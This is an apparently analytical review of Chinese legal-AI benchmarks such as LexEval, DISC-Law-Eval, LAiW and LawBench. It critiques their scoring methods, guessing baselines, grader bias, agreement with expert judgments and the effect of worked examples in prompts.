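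Li and colleagues do not report how many questions in each task have several correct options. Their printed samples have more than one correct option in legal evolution, document proofreading, bias and morality, and exactly one in calculation and privacy. MPT-7B, an American model with little Chinese in its training, scored about 25 on legal rules and on named entities, as it would by guessing one letter on single-answer questions. It scored only 5.0 on legal evolution, 7.1 on bias, 9.6 on morality and 8.6 on privacy. Many questions in those four tasks therefore probably have several correct options, even though the printed privacy sample has only one.

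GPT-4's score of 14.0 on legal evolution is therefore not worse than chance, as it would be if every question had one right answer, but it is still very low. Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle with how the law has changed over time. The strict marking may also lower scores, because a model that knows one of two correct statements scores the same as one that knows neither. Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B, a small model that ranked twelfth overall, scored highest on this task with 19.7, but its lead over GPT-4 is only 17 answers out of 300.

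The sample question for legal calculation includes the rule that the model has to apply, which is that a temporary bank account may stay open for at most two years. A company opened one on 1 January 2017, so the model only has to add two years to find that it expires on 1 January 2019. GPT-4 scored 66.0 on this task and Qwen-14B-Chat scored 44.7.

In the bias sample, the model must pick out the prejudiced statements from four options. The correct answers are that women have little insight (a Chinese saying that refers to them as people with long hair), that men belong outside the home and women in it, and that women should do the washing and cooking. The remaining option is that men should do housework too. The morality sample lists four dishonest ways of selling goods, such as passing off inferior goods as superior ones, and all four are correct answers. In the privacy sample, the model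 must identify the act that violates someone's privacy, which is a doctor disclosing patients' conditions without permission. The other options include exposing a thief and reporting corruption.

GPT-4 scored 65.2 on bias, 55.2 on morality and 75.8 on privacy. Li and colleagues consider these scores far from satisfactory and a serious obstacle to safe use. But a model can recognise a sexist saying and still recommend different sentences for men and women. Hu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on LexEval, likewise criticise the privacy task for mainly testing knowledge of privacy law and not whether a model protects a user's data. They describe a more direct test of fairness, JudiFair, which checks whether a model's sentence changes between cases that differ in a single attribute, such as the defendant's sex.

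The ethics questions also account for much of GPT-4's lead over Qwen-14B-Chat, which is 3.8 points overall but 1.3 without the three ethics tasks. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's average to 53.7, so the format of the questions was not its main difficulty. Researchers still use the test. *LRAS* (2026), for example, lists it among the datasets for a legal model that can search for information.

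### DISC-Law-Eval's examination questions

Yue and colleagues built DISC-Law-Eval to evaluate their legal model, DISC-LawLLM. They made the model by training Baichuan-13B, a general Chinese model, on about 403,000 examples, most of them legal. The larger part of the test is 2,563 multiple-choice questions from six sources, at three levels of difficulty. The table shows how many questions have one correct option and how many have several. It also shows how many DISC-LawLLM and GPT-3.5 each answered correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

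| Source | Difficulty | One correct | Several correct | DISC-LawLLM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National judicial examination | Hard | 537 | 463 | 318 | 245 |
| Patent agent examination | Hard | 118 | 276 | 99 | 91 |
| Accountancy examination | Hard | 197 | 120 | 101 | 109 |
| Graduate entrance examination | Normal | 320 | 87 | 185 | 189 |
| Public service examination | Easy | 170 | 0 | 97 | 91 |
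| Basic legal knowledge | Easy | 275 | 0 | 151 | 149 |
| All | | 1,617 | 946 | 951 | 874 |

Readers can calculate the score expected from guessing on DISC-Law-Eval, but not on LexEval. If every question has four options, a blind guess is right 25 per cent of the time on single-answer questions and about 9 per cent of the time on questions with at least two correct options, which have 11 possible answers. Over the whole set, guessing would score about 19 per cent. DISC-LawLLM scored 37.10 per cent and GPT-3.5 scored 34.10 per cent. Two other legal models, LexiLaw and LawGPT, scored 21.50 and 20.60 per cent, barely more than guessing.

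DISC-LawLLM answered 77 more questions correctly than GPT-3.5, but 73 of them came from the judicial examination. On the other five sources together, it led by only 633 to 629. Its training data included about 12,000 judicial examination items. Many legal models had trained on JEC-QA, which covers this examination from 2007 to 2017, so Yue and colleagues took their test questions from 2018 to 2022 to keep the comparison fair. This guards against copied questions, but practice on eleven years of an examination is still good preparation for the next five. They describe no such precaution for the other five sources, although the training data also included questions from various law examinations and knowledge contests.

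Yue and colleagues cite their model's results on questions with several correct options as evidence of strong legal reasoning. On the judicial examination, it got 92 of these right and GPT-3.5 got 49, but on the patent examination the scores were 51 and 47. Better reasoning in general should have produced similar gains on both. They also left GPT-4 out of the comparison, although OpenAI had released it six months earlier.

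### GPT-3.5 as examiner

The other part of DISC-Law-Eval has 300 questions that need a written answer. Yue and colleagues compiled them by hand from requests for legal advice, online posts, legal publications and court documents, and wrote or selected a reference answer for each. GPT-3.5 compares the model's answer with the reference and marks it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. An accurate answer agrees with the reference, a complete answer leaves out none of the reference's details, and a clear answer has rigorous legal analysis and well-organised sentences. The instructions tell GPT-3.5 not to let length influence its mark for completeness.

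DISC-LawLLM had the highest average, 3.39, followed by Baichuan-13B-Chat with 3.25 and ChatLaw with 3.19. The lowest of the eight models averaged 2.86, about half a mark below DISC-LawLLM on a five-point scale. Yue and colleagues emphasise a 6 per cent gain over ChatLaw, but Baichuan-13B-Chat is the more informative comparison because it is a general chat model built on the same base as DISC-LawLLM. Baichuan-13B-Chat scored higher than DISC-LawLLM on completeness (3.34 against 3.12).

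Yue and colleagues had also used GPT-3.5 to help make DISC-LawLLM, by having it rewrite training answers as legal syllogisms, which state the rule, then the facts and then the conclusion. DISC-LawLLM's clearest lead was on clarity, the criterion that rewards well-organised legal reasoning (3.59, against 3.35 for the next best). The training may have worked, or GPT-3.5 may have given higher marks to answers in a form that it had itself produced. Yue and colleagues supplied reference answers to reduce such a bias, and these should help, but separating the two explanations would have required lawyers to mark at least a sample of the 300. GPT-3.5 itself answered only 34 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, fewer than DISC-LawLLM.

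The two parts of the test are also scored on different scales, so averaging their scores is a mistake. Hou and colleagues give DISC-LawLLM a single DISC-Law-Eval score of 20.25, which is the mean of 37.10 per cent and 3.39 marks out of 5, and they calculate the scores for the four other models in that column the same way. The written answers hardly affect the result. A reader who compared 20.25 with the LawBench scores in the next columns would badly underrate the model.

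### DISC-LawLLM on other people's tests

DISC-Law-Eval and the model that wins it, DISC-LawLLM, come from the same team, so the model's results on other tests are better evidence. *InternLM-Law* reports LawBench results for a smaller version, DISC-Law-7B, which scored 41.60 with zero-shot prompts and 43.99 with one worked example. It scored well above other legal models such as Fuzi-Mingcha and ChatLaw, but about the same as Qwen-1.5-7B, a general model of the same size (41.41), and more than ten points below GPT-4. DISC-LawLLM's training data included several of the datasets that LawBench uses, so these scores may overstate its ability.

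The same team put 100 open questions to several legal models and asked GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was better than GPT-4's own. DISC-Law-7B won 25 per cent of the comparisons on legal advice, 10 per cent on case analysis and none on legal reasoning, for an average of 11.7 per cent. Using GPT-4 as both opponent and judge probably lowered these figures. In a test on very long judgments, DISC-Law-7B had an F1 of 36.72, against 84.73 for InternLM-Law.

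Yue and colleagues were promoting their own model, which was trained partly on material from the LawBench team and came first on LawBench. Their results for DISC-Law-7B against Qwen and GPT-4 are less open to suspicion of bias, because neither Qwen nor GPT-4 was their product. The evidence supports their claim that their model was better than earlier legal models, but it does not show an advantage over good general models.

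### Who writes the questions and who grades the answers

LexEval also tested a model built by its own first author, Haitao Li. The model, LexiLaw, came 20th of 38 with a score of 24.6. The paper makes no claims for LexiLaw, so this result gives little reason to suspect that the questions favour it.

Examination boards and the compilers of public question banks wrote the multiple-choice questions in DISC-Law-Eval. Examiners have reason to write clear questions with defensible answers, but they write them to test people, who can't memorise every past paper. LexEval's commissioned questions were new when the experts wrote them, so the models of 2023 are less likely to have seen them in training, but this doesn't hold for models trained after the release. It is less clear who wrote the 300 open questions in DISC-Law-Eval. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for invented content in the work of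 legal AI systems, describes them as constructed by experts, but Yue and colleagues say only that they constructed them manually.

A program grades all the multiple-choice answers in both suites, and anyone can check its marks against the key. For written answers, LexEval counts the words shared with a reference answer, while DISC-Law-Eval uses GPT-3.5 as the grader. Unlike a word count, GPT-3.5 could in principle recognise a correct conclusion in different wording, but its marks depend on how well it handles Chinese law. Neither team had lawyers grade the models' answers.

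## What does LAiW test, and do its scores agree with legal experts?

Dai and colleagues objected that DISC-Law-Eval does not sort its tasks by legal ability, which makes a model's weak points hard to find, and that nobody knew whether the marks GPT-3.5 gave matched those of human graders. They therefore arranged LAiW's 14 tasks by the steps of legal reasoning, scored every answer with a program, and compared a sample of the scores with three legal experts' assessments of the answers.

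### Fourteen tasks and the legal syllogism

LAiW's three levels follow the legal syllogism, in which a rule is applied to facts to reach a conclusion. For example, if the rule is that anyone who steals property commits theft, and a man took his neighbour's motorcycle and sold it, then he is guilty of theft. Basic information retrieval covers finding the rule and the relevant facts. Legal foundation inference covers partial conclusions, such as the charge, the sentence or the point in dispute. Complex legal application covers whole pieces of work, such as writing a court's reasoning or advising a client. These level names come from the 2024 preprint of the LAiW paper. The version published at the COLING conference in 2025 omits some of the statistics used below.

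The table shows what the model must do in each task, with scores for GPT-4, the legal-specific Fuzi-Mingcha and Chinese-LLaMA-7B, a small general model.

| Level | Task | Questions | What the model must do | GPT-4 | Fuzi-Mingcha | Chinese-LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information retrieval | Article recommendation | 1,000 | Choose one of 3 articles | 99.20 | 58.95 | 24.39 |
| | Element recognition | 1,000 | Choose among 20 labels for a labour dispute | 82.27 | 12.58 | 7.45 |
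| | Named entities | 1,040 | Extract a suspect, victim, time, stolen item or value | 80.67 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| | Summarization | 364 | Summarise a judgment | 42.72 | 47.92 | 30.77 |
| | Case recognition | 2,000 | Decide whether a case is criminal or civil | 99.75 | 78.57 | 48.97 |
| Legal foundation inference | Dispute focus | 306 | Choose one of 10 issues | 80.50 | 4.70 | 2.02 |
| | Similar cases | 260 | Choose which of 2 cases is closer to a third | 45.94 | 20.84 | 0.76 |
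| | Charge prediction | 827 | Choose one of 3 charges | 100.00 | 31.53 | 31.79 |
| | Prison term | 349 | Choose one of 3 ranges | 65.58 | 48.40 | 1.03 |
| | Civil trial prediction | 800 | Predict whether the court grants a claim fully, partly or not at all | 70.43 | 32.66 | 65.24 |
| | Examination questions | 855 | Choose one of 4 answers | 53.14 | 26.64 | 8.63 |
| Complex legal application | Judicial reasoning | 834 | Write the court's reasoning in a loan case | 37.22 | 49.55 | 26.34 |
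| | Case understanding | 1,054 | Copy out the clause that answers a question | 96.19 | 80.48 | 62.31 |
| | Consultation | 916 | Answer a request for legal advice | 42.66 | 34.10 | 13.81 |

Most of this material comes from the same contests and public collections that supplied LawBench. Because each task has its own dataset, a model never works through a whole case. It may find the article for a theft, predict the sentence for a road accident and write the reasoning for an unpaid loan, and a mistake in the first step has no effect on the others. In a real syllogism, using the wrong rule makes the conclusion unsound. *JurisBench*, a newer benchmark for Chinese civil litigation, is closer to practice because its four phases follow a judge's work and depend on one another.

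### How LAiW computes a score

Dai and colleagues use three measures. The nine tasks with fixed options get an F1 score, and the entity task gets the share of entities that the model extracted correctly. The four writing and copying tasks get the mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, where ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. The total is

total = ⅓ × (mean of the 5 retrieval tasks + mean of the 6 inference tasks + mean of the 3 application tasks).

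GPT-4 scored (80.92 + 69.27 + 58.69) ÷ 3 = 69.63, the highest of the 18 models. ChatGPT was second with 64.09, and Baichuan2-13B-Chat, a general Chinese model, was third with 48.04. The best legal-specific model, Fuzi-Mingcha, scored 40.62. The leaderboard has had no new models since January 2024, so these results don't cover newer models.

All three application tasks use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and each is worth a ninth of the total. The summarization task also uses it and is worth a fifteenth, so 40 per cent of a model's score depends on word overlap.

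### How hard the tasks are

In article recommendation, the model reads the facts of a criminal case and chooses among Articles 133, 264 and 234 of the Criminal Law, which cover traffic offences, theft and intentional injury. The prompt summarizes each article, so a model can match a case about a stolen phone to the article on theft without knowing any Chinese law. GPT-4 scored 99.20 on this task. It scored 52.47 on the LawBench task that uses cases from the same 2018 contest but requires the model to supply the article number itself.

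One of the three descriptions does not fit its cases. Dai and colleagues say the traffic cases concern dangerous driving, which in China includes drunk driving that harms nobody, but the prompt describes Article 133 as covering violations that cause a serious accident. The mismatch hardly affects the scores, because no other option mentions traffic.

Charge prediction is just as narrow. The source data cover 149 charges, but Dai and colleagues kept only three: theft, intentional injury and drug trafficking. GPT-4 got all 827 questions right and ChatGPT got 821, so the task cannot distinguish between stronger models. Telling criminal from civil cases is easier still. The sample text, about a man who felled 128 poplars without a permit, opens with the county prosecutor's office accusing him, which shows that the case is criminal.

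Two of the inference tasks are harder. In the dispute focus task, GPT-4 scored 80.50 and ChatGPT 57.16, but none of the other 16 models scored above 14.18. Some of the ten options are difficult to tell apart, such as "liability determination" and "responsibility assumption". On the examination questions, GPT-4 answered 453 of 855 (53 per cent) correctly, close to its 55.20 on LawBench's questions from the same collection. None of the seven legal-specific models reached 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

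### Scores that a fixed answer can earn

Chinese-LLaMA-7B scored 65.24 on civil trial prediction, only five points below GPT-4, although it did very badly on nearly everything else. Readers can check whether the model was predicting outcomes at all, because the preprint's appendix reports the Matthews correlation between each model's answers and the correct ones for every classification task. The correlation is 1 if all the answers are right and about 0 if they are unrelated to the facts. A model that always gives the same answer has a correlation of 0, however often that answer is right.

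Chinese-LLaMA-7B's correlation on this task was −0.01, and GPT-4's was 0.27. Chinese-LLaMA-7B chose the most common outcome almost every time. That outcome was correct for about 77 per cent of the claims, so a program that always chose it would have an F1 of about 67. HanFei, a legal-specific model, got its F1 of 66.81 the same way, with a correlation of 0.02. The F1 scores wrongly ranked both models above ChatGPT (62.85), which had a correlation of 0.19 and so made some use of the facts.

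The civil task also raises the averages of such models considerably. HanFei averaged 16.33 on legal foundation inference, and 11.1 of those points came from this one task, in which it did not use the facts.

On prison terms, Chinese-LLaMA-7B, Baichuan-7B and the legal-specific LaWGPT also chose the same range for every defendant. That range was correct in only 26 of 349 cases, so each model scored 1.03. Their scores of 55 to 65 on the civil task and 1 on this one reflect how often their usual answer was correct in each dataset.

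The correlations are even more revealing for similar cases, where the model reads three loan cases and decides whether B or C is closer to A. GPT-4 chose correctly in 148 of 260 questions, or 57 per cent. ChatGLM-6B, a small Chinese model, gave the same letter every time and was right in 143. GPT-4's accuracy, F1 and correlation (0.11) together imply that it gave the more common letter 245 times and the other 15 times. Random guessing would have scored about 50 on F1, more than GPT-4's 45.94. This task therefore can't show which model is better at comparing cases. Dai and colleagues dropped the correlations for similar cases and charge prediction from the 2025 conference version.

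### Do the models lack legal logic?

Most of the legal-specific models scored higher on complex legal application than on retrieval and inference, the two levels that should prepare for it. HanFei, for example, averaged 37.42 on retrieval, 16.33 on inference and 53.31 on application. Dai and colleagues conclude that such models have learned to write in a legal style without grasping the reasoning behind it, and so cannot identify the rule and the facts or reason from them to a conclusion. This is plausible and, if correct, would be a serious problem for anyone who trusts an answer because it is well written.

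The scoring offers a simpler explanation. A model that writes fluent Chinese about the right subject shares many words with any reference text and gets some ROUGE credit, while a model that names the wrong option, or names the right one in the wrong form, gets nothing. Scores from the top and bottom levels are therefore not directly comparable. If this explains the pattern, general models without legal training should show it too, and they do. Llama-7B, an early Meta model with little Chinese in its training, averaged 11.12 on retrieval and 22.54 on application. Of the 18 models, 14 scored higher on application than on retrieval.

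Much of the difference comes from one task, case understanding. LAiW places it in the most difficult level, but the answer is always a clause in the document the model has just read. The 18 models averaged 71.2 on it and 71.4 on telling criminal from civil cases, the two highest averages in the benchmark. Five of the seven legal-specific models scored between 15 and 23 points higher on application than on retrieval. Without case understanding, the gap shrinks to between 2 and 9 points.

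The retrieval and inference scores also depend heavily on the format of the reply. In charge prediction, the model must answer with an arbitrary number that the prompt assigns to the charge, such as 69 for theft. Lawyer-LLaMA gave no usable answer to 99 per cent of these questions and scored 0.24. ChatLaw gave no usable answers in the dispute focus, similar case and examination tasks. It also scored zero on judicial reasoning and consultation, with dashes in place of its ROUGE scores. Its developers built it to give legal advice, so it probably failed to run properly in these tests.

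Dai and colleagues also compare legal-specific models with the general models they were built from. Each pair is tested on the same tasks, so their scores share a scale. Fuzi-Mingcha scored 2 points higher than its base model, ChatGLM-6B, on application, but about 12 lower on retrieval and 10 lower on inference. They infer that training on legal questions and answers improves a model's legal writing style but weakens its legal logic.

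The missing answers account for a good part of that loss too. In charge prediction, the score fell from 67.57 for ChatGLM-6B to 31.53 for Fuzi-Mingcha, while the share of questions without a usable answer rose from 29 to 74 per cent. Among the usable answers, the share that was right fell only from 85 to 77 per cent, so Fuzi-Mingcha was still fairly good at recognising theft when it answered in the required form.

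HanFei fits their interpretation better. It answered nearly all the charge questions in the required form and got 83 per cent of them wrong, although each had only three options. Its drafts of court reasoning were still among the closest to the originals. Dai and colleagues nevertheless recommend that others follow its example, because its developers trained it on a large body of legal text before teaching it to follow instructions. Its score of 24 per cent on the examination questions does not support that advice.

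### What the experts preferred

To compare the automatic scores with human judgment, Dai and colleagues chose GPT-4, ChatGPT and the four legal-specific models that scored best. They used 50 consultation items and 50 judicial reasoning items. Three experts compared each model's text with a reference answer and marked which was better, without knowing which model had written the text. The position of the model's text varied from item to item. The win rate is the share of items in which an expert preferred the model's text to the reference.

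The experts judged judicial reasoning on completeness, relevance and accuracy, where accuracy included citing the right articles and not inventing facts. They judged consultation on fluency, relevance and how well the reply understood the legal problem. The automatic scores in the table seem to cover the same 50 items, since they differ from the scores for the full benchmark.

| Model | Judicial reasoning: automatic score | Mean win rate (experts A, B, C) | Consultation: automatic score | Mean win rate (experts A, B, C) |
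|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.72 | 0.38 (0.34, 0.22, 0.58) | 43.97 | 0.85 (0.98, 0.88, 0.68) |
| ChatGPT | 41.74 | 0.35 (0.22, 0.18, 0.66) | 48.79 | 0.79 (0.82, 0.90, 0.66) |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 63.58 | 0.65 (0.74, 0.26, 0.94) | 35.22 | 0.51 (0.40, 0.72, 0.40) |
| HanFei | 60.13 | 0.59 (0.58, 0.34, 0.86) | 27.06 | 0.33 (0.34, 0.38, 0.26) |
| LexiLaw | 43.48 | 0.31 (0.18, 0.28, 0.48) | 25.53 | 0.24 (0.22, 0.26, 0.24) |
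| Lawyer-LLaMA | 39.61 | 0.30 (0.18, 0.12, 0.60) | 33.27 | 0.51 (0.46, 0.74, 0.32) |

Within each task, the automatic scores and the mean win rates put the models in nearly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.94 for judicial reasoning and 0.93 for consultation. A random ranking of the six models would agree this well on judicial reasoning only about once in 120 attempts. Dai and colleagues take the similarity as support for their automatic evaluation. It does support using the scores to rank models on one task, even though ROUGE-L can badly misjudge a single answer.

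LAiW's scores agree with the experts mostly on large differences between models. In judicial reasoning, two models scored above 60 and had win rates of about 0.6, while the other four scored between 39 and 45 and had win rates between 0.30 and 0.38. ROUGE separated these two groups, but it ranked LexiLaw above ChatGPT, which the experts did not. In consultation, ROUGE scored ChatGPT nearly five points above GPT-4, but the experts preferred GPT-4. Dai and colleagues had used ChatGPT to rewrite the reference answers, so its style was closest to that of the references, which gave it an advantage unrelated to law.

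The automatic scores match the experts' preferences less closely when compared across the two tasks. GPT-4's scores were almost equal, 44.72 and 43.97, but its win rates were 0.38 and 0.85. Lawyer-LLaMA's score was lower in consultation than in the other task, but its win rate was higher. Ranking all twelve pairs of scores and win rates together lowers the correlation to 0.66. LAiW's total still averages the tasks, which treats a point of ROUGE as equivalent in both.

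The win rates for judicial reasoning and consultation also can't be compared directly. Models were judged against a real court's reasoning in the first task and against reworked replies from a public question-and-answer dataset in the second. GPT-4's win rate of 0.85 in consultation may therefore reflect weak reference answers as much as good advice. Dai and colleagues attribute the low win rates in judicial reasoning to a lack of legal logic. Three of the six models did worse in consultation, although Dai and colleagues say that all of them did better on that task, where fluency counts for more.

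The comparison also leaves out much of what LAiW scores automatically. Its 50 judicial reasoning items are criminal cases, ten each of kidnapping, trafficking in women and children, fraud, robbery and extortion, but LAiW's own judicial reasoning task contains only private loan disputes. No expert judged Baichuan2-13B-Chat, which had the highest automatic score on that task (52.61).

### How far the experts agreed with each other

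The three experts were graduate students in criminal law on the research team. They disagreed strongly about judicial reasoning. Expert A preferred Fuzi-Mingcha's text to the court's in 74 per cent of the cases, expert B in 26 per cent and expert C in 94 per cent. Dai and colleagues describe A and B as similar and C as the exception, but A's figure is closer to C's.

The three experts' agreement scores averaged 0.56 for judicial reasoning and 0.68 for consultation. The paper does not define the measure, but the figures fit the average share of identical verdicts between pairs of experts. If the experts had preferred each model as often as they did, but their verdicts on individual texts had been unrelated, the scores would have been about 0.50 and 0.59. The experts were therefore not much more consistent than chance about which individual texts were better.

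The experts were more consistent about which models were better, at least in consultation, where their three rankings differ only in the order of models next to each other. In judicial reasoning, the rank correlation between two experts ranged from 0.14 to 0.78, and the correlation between the automatic score and a single expert ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. The correlation of 0.94 appears only after averaging the three experts, so the automatic score predicted the panel's view better than any one member's. With six models and three experts, another panel could have produced a noticeably different figure.

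Comparing a model's answers with reference answers also does not show how well a lawyer would do on the same questions. *LexGenius* (2025), a later Chinese benchmark, includes a baseline from six legal professionals. LAiW has no such baseline, so GPT-4's score of 53 on its examination questions, for example, can be compared only with other models' scores.

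## How much do worked examples in the prompt change the scores?

Most of the scores above come from zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples. A worked example shows the model the form of reply that the scoring program accepts, so it could raise the score of a model that would otherwise give the right answer in the wrong form. Examples usually change a model's overall score by less than three points, but its scores on single tasks can rise or fall by more than 20.

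LawBench and LexEval tested models both with and without examples. LawBench reports a single prompt length for each task, so all 500 questions in a task apparently share the same randomly drawn example. LexEval also uses the same three examples throughout a task. DISC-Law-Eval reports results on its examination questions only with a few examples, and LAiW reports results only without any, so neither can show how much examples change the scores.

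### LawBench with one example

The table shows the averages and abstention rates of eight LawBench models in the 2024 edition.

| Model | Type | Score, zero-shot | Score, one-shot | Abstention, zero-shot | Abstention, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-72B | General | 56.26 | 57.38 | 2.61 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4 | General | 52.35 | 53.85 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| InternLM2-7B | General | 45.80 | 48.53 | 2.01 | 2.25 |
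| InternLM2-20B | General | 40.47 | 47.74 | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| StableBeluga2 | General | 39.23 | 38.97 | 5.00 | 5.70 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | Legal | 33.05 | 28.78 | 7.70 | 8.40 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory | Legal | 31.41 | 27.74 | 4.40 | 1.80 |
| LexiLaw | Legal | 28.78 | 26.41 | 7.90 | 8.80 |

Of the 21 models, 11 scored higher with the example and 10 scored lower. All nine general models built for Chinese improved, and so did ChatGPT and GPT-4. All six legal-specific models got worse, as did StableBeluga2 and Meta's three LLaMA-2 chat models.

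Adding a worked example to the prompt left the top four places unchanged, but InternLM2-20B rose from eighth to fifth. Without the example, it scored 5.3 points below the smaller InternLM2-7B, an apparent exception to the rule that larger models do better. With the example, the gap was only 0.8 points. Among the legal models, Fuzi-Mingcha lost first place to ChatLaw-13B, which scored 32.76 without the example and 32.63 with it.

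Fei and colleagues suggest that training mainly on legal instructions weakened the legal models' ability to follow other instructions, including the pattern set by an example. This fits the six legal models but doesn't explain why StableBeluga2 and the LLaMA-2 models, which had no special legal training, also got worse. Legal training also doesn't always have this effect, since DISC-Law-7B scored higher with an example.

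### Large swings behind LexEval's averages

The next table shows five of LexEval's 23 tasks for four models. The first number in each cell is the zero-shot score and the second is the score with three examples.

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen-14B-Chat | Qwen-7B-Chat | InternLM-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal elements | 79.8 → 96.8 | 93.4 → 95.4 | 79.8 → 82.2 | 61.4 → 84.0 |
| Named entities | 96.2 → 98.0 | 91.8 → 88.2 | 92.0 → 49.2 | 53.8 → 85.4 |
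| Charge prediction | 80.3 → 79.7 | 80.2 → 58.6 | 79.2 → 78.1 | 79.3 → 79.4 |
| Penalty prediction | 53.7 → 53.1 | 27.9 → 61.2 | 53.2 → 61.6 | 28.8 → 33.4 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 25.0 → 22.4 | 33.9 → 12.0 | 30.8 → 27.1 | 19.6 → 16.7 |
| Average of all 23 tasks | 52.4 → 53.7 | 48.6 → 49.9 | 44.8 → 42.9 | 36.9 → 39.7 |

With three worked examples for each task, whether each Qwen model's average rose or fell depended on a single task. Qwen-14B-Chat's average rose by 1.3 points, though its score on a typical task changed by nearly seven. Without penalty prediction, its average would have fallen slightly. Qwen-7B-Chat's average fell by 1.9 points, almost entirely because of the named-entity task.

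The same examples can also raise one model's score and lower another's. The three examples for the named-entity task raised InternLM-7B-Chat's score by 31.6 points but lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's by 42.8 and ChatGPT's by 23.0. An average over models therefore doesn't show whether examples help a particular model on a particular task.

Li and colleagues describe the gains from examples as slight and unstable, which matches their results. They name Qwen-14B-Chat as a model that may get worse with examples, but their table shows its average rising. They may have meant Qwen-7B-Chat. Their few-shot table lists only the ten models that scored highest with examples, eight of which improved. Models that did badly with examples were less likely to be listed, so the table probably makes examples look more helpful than they were across all 38 models.

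### Does the example teach the format?

Worked examples barely changed most abstention rates in LawBench, which suggests that they didn't raise scores mainly by teaching models to reply in a form the program can read. InternLM2-20B gained 7.27 points while its abstention rate fell by only 0.12, and GPT-4 gained 1.50 points while its rate rose by 0.10. Wisdom-Interrogatory was an exception, as its rate fell by more than half, but its score dropped too.

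However, the abstention rate leaves out the six tasks in which the program scores the whole reply, and the strongest models gained mainly on these. All of Qwen-1.5-72B's gain came from them, since its gains and losses on the other 14 tasks almost exactly cancelled out. The six tasks also accounted for more than four fifths of GPT-4's gain.

In reading comprehension, the reference answers average only 25 characters and extra words lower the score, so an example with a short answer shows the model how much to write. With such an example in the prompt, scores rose from 56.50 to 64.80 for GPT-4, from 66.47 to 78.46 for Qwen-1.5-72B and from 33.45 to 70.72 for InternLM2-20B. The models probably didn't understand the court documents any better.

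Most of the rest of GPT-4's gain came from dispute focus, where its score rose from 41.65 without an example to 46.00 with one. But the score without an example seems to leave out some questions, so the two are not quite comparable. When the researchers repeated the test at temperature 0, GPT-4 scored 44.60 on dispute focus without the example and 44.40 with it. Its average over all 20 tasks still rose by about 1.4 points, and reading comprehension again showed the largest gain.

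The results for proofreading, another of the six tasks, are doubtful. Qwen-1.5-72B scores 35.01 both with and without the example, and three other models also have the same score in both conditions, to two decimal places. This is unlikely to be chance. The researchers may have scored the same replies twice, in which case the effect of the example on these models is unknown.

### When the example misleads

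In LawBench's argument mining task, the model picks which of five defence statements answers a prosecution claim. With an example in the prompt, Wisdom-Interrogatory's score fell from 10.60 to 0.20, or one correct answer out of 500, and Lawyer-LLaMA's fell from 9.60 to 0.40, or two correct answers. The researchers read the replies and report in *LawBench* that both models tended to copy the example.

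A model that copied only the example's single-letter answer would still get about a fifth of the questions right if the correct letters were evenly spread. The two models scored almost zero, so they must have written something else, perhaps the example's whole list of options. The program would then find several letters in the reply and mark it wrong rather than count it as an abstention. This may partly explain why Wisdom-Interrogatory abstained less and scored lower.

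Fuzi-Mingcha's losses were spread more widely. Its score fell from 54.32 to 31.43 on summaries, from 25.19 to 3.86 on finding the article that fits the facts, and from 19.59 to 2.40 on dispute focus. Its abstention rate rose by only 0.7 points, so missing answers explain little of the 4.27-point fall in its average. The researchers think the model recognised the example but could not use it properly.

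An example can also correct a misunderstanding. Without one, ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model, treated the criminal damages task as an order to act as a judge and impose a fine. With an example, its score on that task rose from 16.80 to 42.80. But its score for sorting users' questions by topic fell from 22.40 to 4.80, and its average score rose by less than two points.

### Does the example supply knowledge?

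One worked example can hardly teach a model enough law to answer 500 unrelated questions. On the 1,000 questions in LawBench's two examination sets, Qwen-1.5-72B answered 18 fewer correctly with the example than without it, and GPT-4 answered three more. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Three examples raised scores on LexEval's legal rule task, which tests whether a model recognises the text of an article. Qwen-14B-Chat rose from 38.6 to 49.7 and GPT-4 from 35.4 to 42.3, gains too large to be chance on 1,000 questions. Three examples can contain only a handful of the articles in the Criminal Law and the Civil Code, so they more likely clarified what the question was asking for, or that only one option was right, than taught the models the law. Li and colleagues also doubt that examples are a good way to give a model legal knowledge.

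GPT-4's largest gains on LexEval also seem to come from format. They were on legal elements (17.0 points) and on relations between the people and things in a text (19.4 points). Without these two tasks, its average would have fallen slightly. In both, a text can have several correct labels or relations, but LexEval's instructions don't specify how many options to choose. An example with two letters as its answer would show the model that it can choose more than one.

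Examples can also suggest which answer is most common. On LexEval's penalty task, which has five fixed options, the two Qwen models scored 25 points apart without examples, but both scored between 61 and 62 with them. They may have learned what the options mean, or they may have begun to give the most common option nearly every time, as some models did on LAiW's civil trial task. Knowing how often each option is correct would help to distinguish these explanations, but LexEval does not publish this.

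### When the prompt is too long

Examples also take up space in the prompt, which LawBench cuts off after 2,048 tokens. The example comes before the test item, so the cut removes the end of the item, which in reading comprehension is the question about the document.

Few questions run into this limit. LawBench reports that 82 of its 10,000 prompts are longer than 2,048 characters without an example, and 89 with one. Seven more overlong prompts could not have moved any model's average noticeably. The count understates the problem for some models, because the limit is in tokens and models trained mainly on English often need two or three tokens for one Chinese character. The three LLaMA-2 chat models fell from about 5 points to about 1 on reading comprehension, which might happen if the program had cut off the questions. But StableBeluga2, which is built on LLaMA-2 and splits text into the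 same tokens, rose slightly, from 52.03 to 53.55. Truncation is therefore probably not the main cause even for the LLaMA-2 chat models.

Length is a more serious problem in LexEval, which has longer texts and uses three examples. Li and colleagues cut overlong prompts in the middle because the beginning and end are likely to matter most. If the three examples are each as long as the question, the question comes last, and the program keeps equal amounts from both ends, then any question longer than half of the model's length limit loses some of its text. In a zero-shot prompt, the question could fill nearly the whole limit without being cut.

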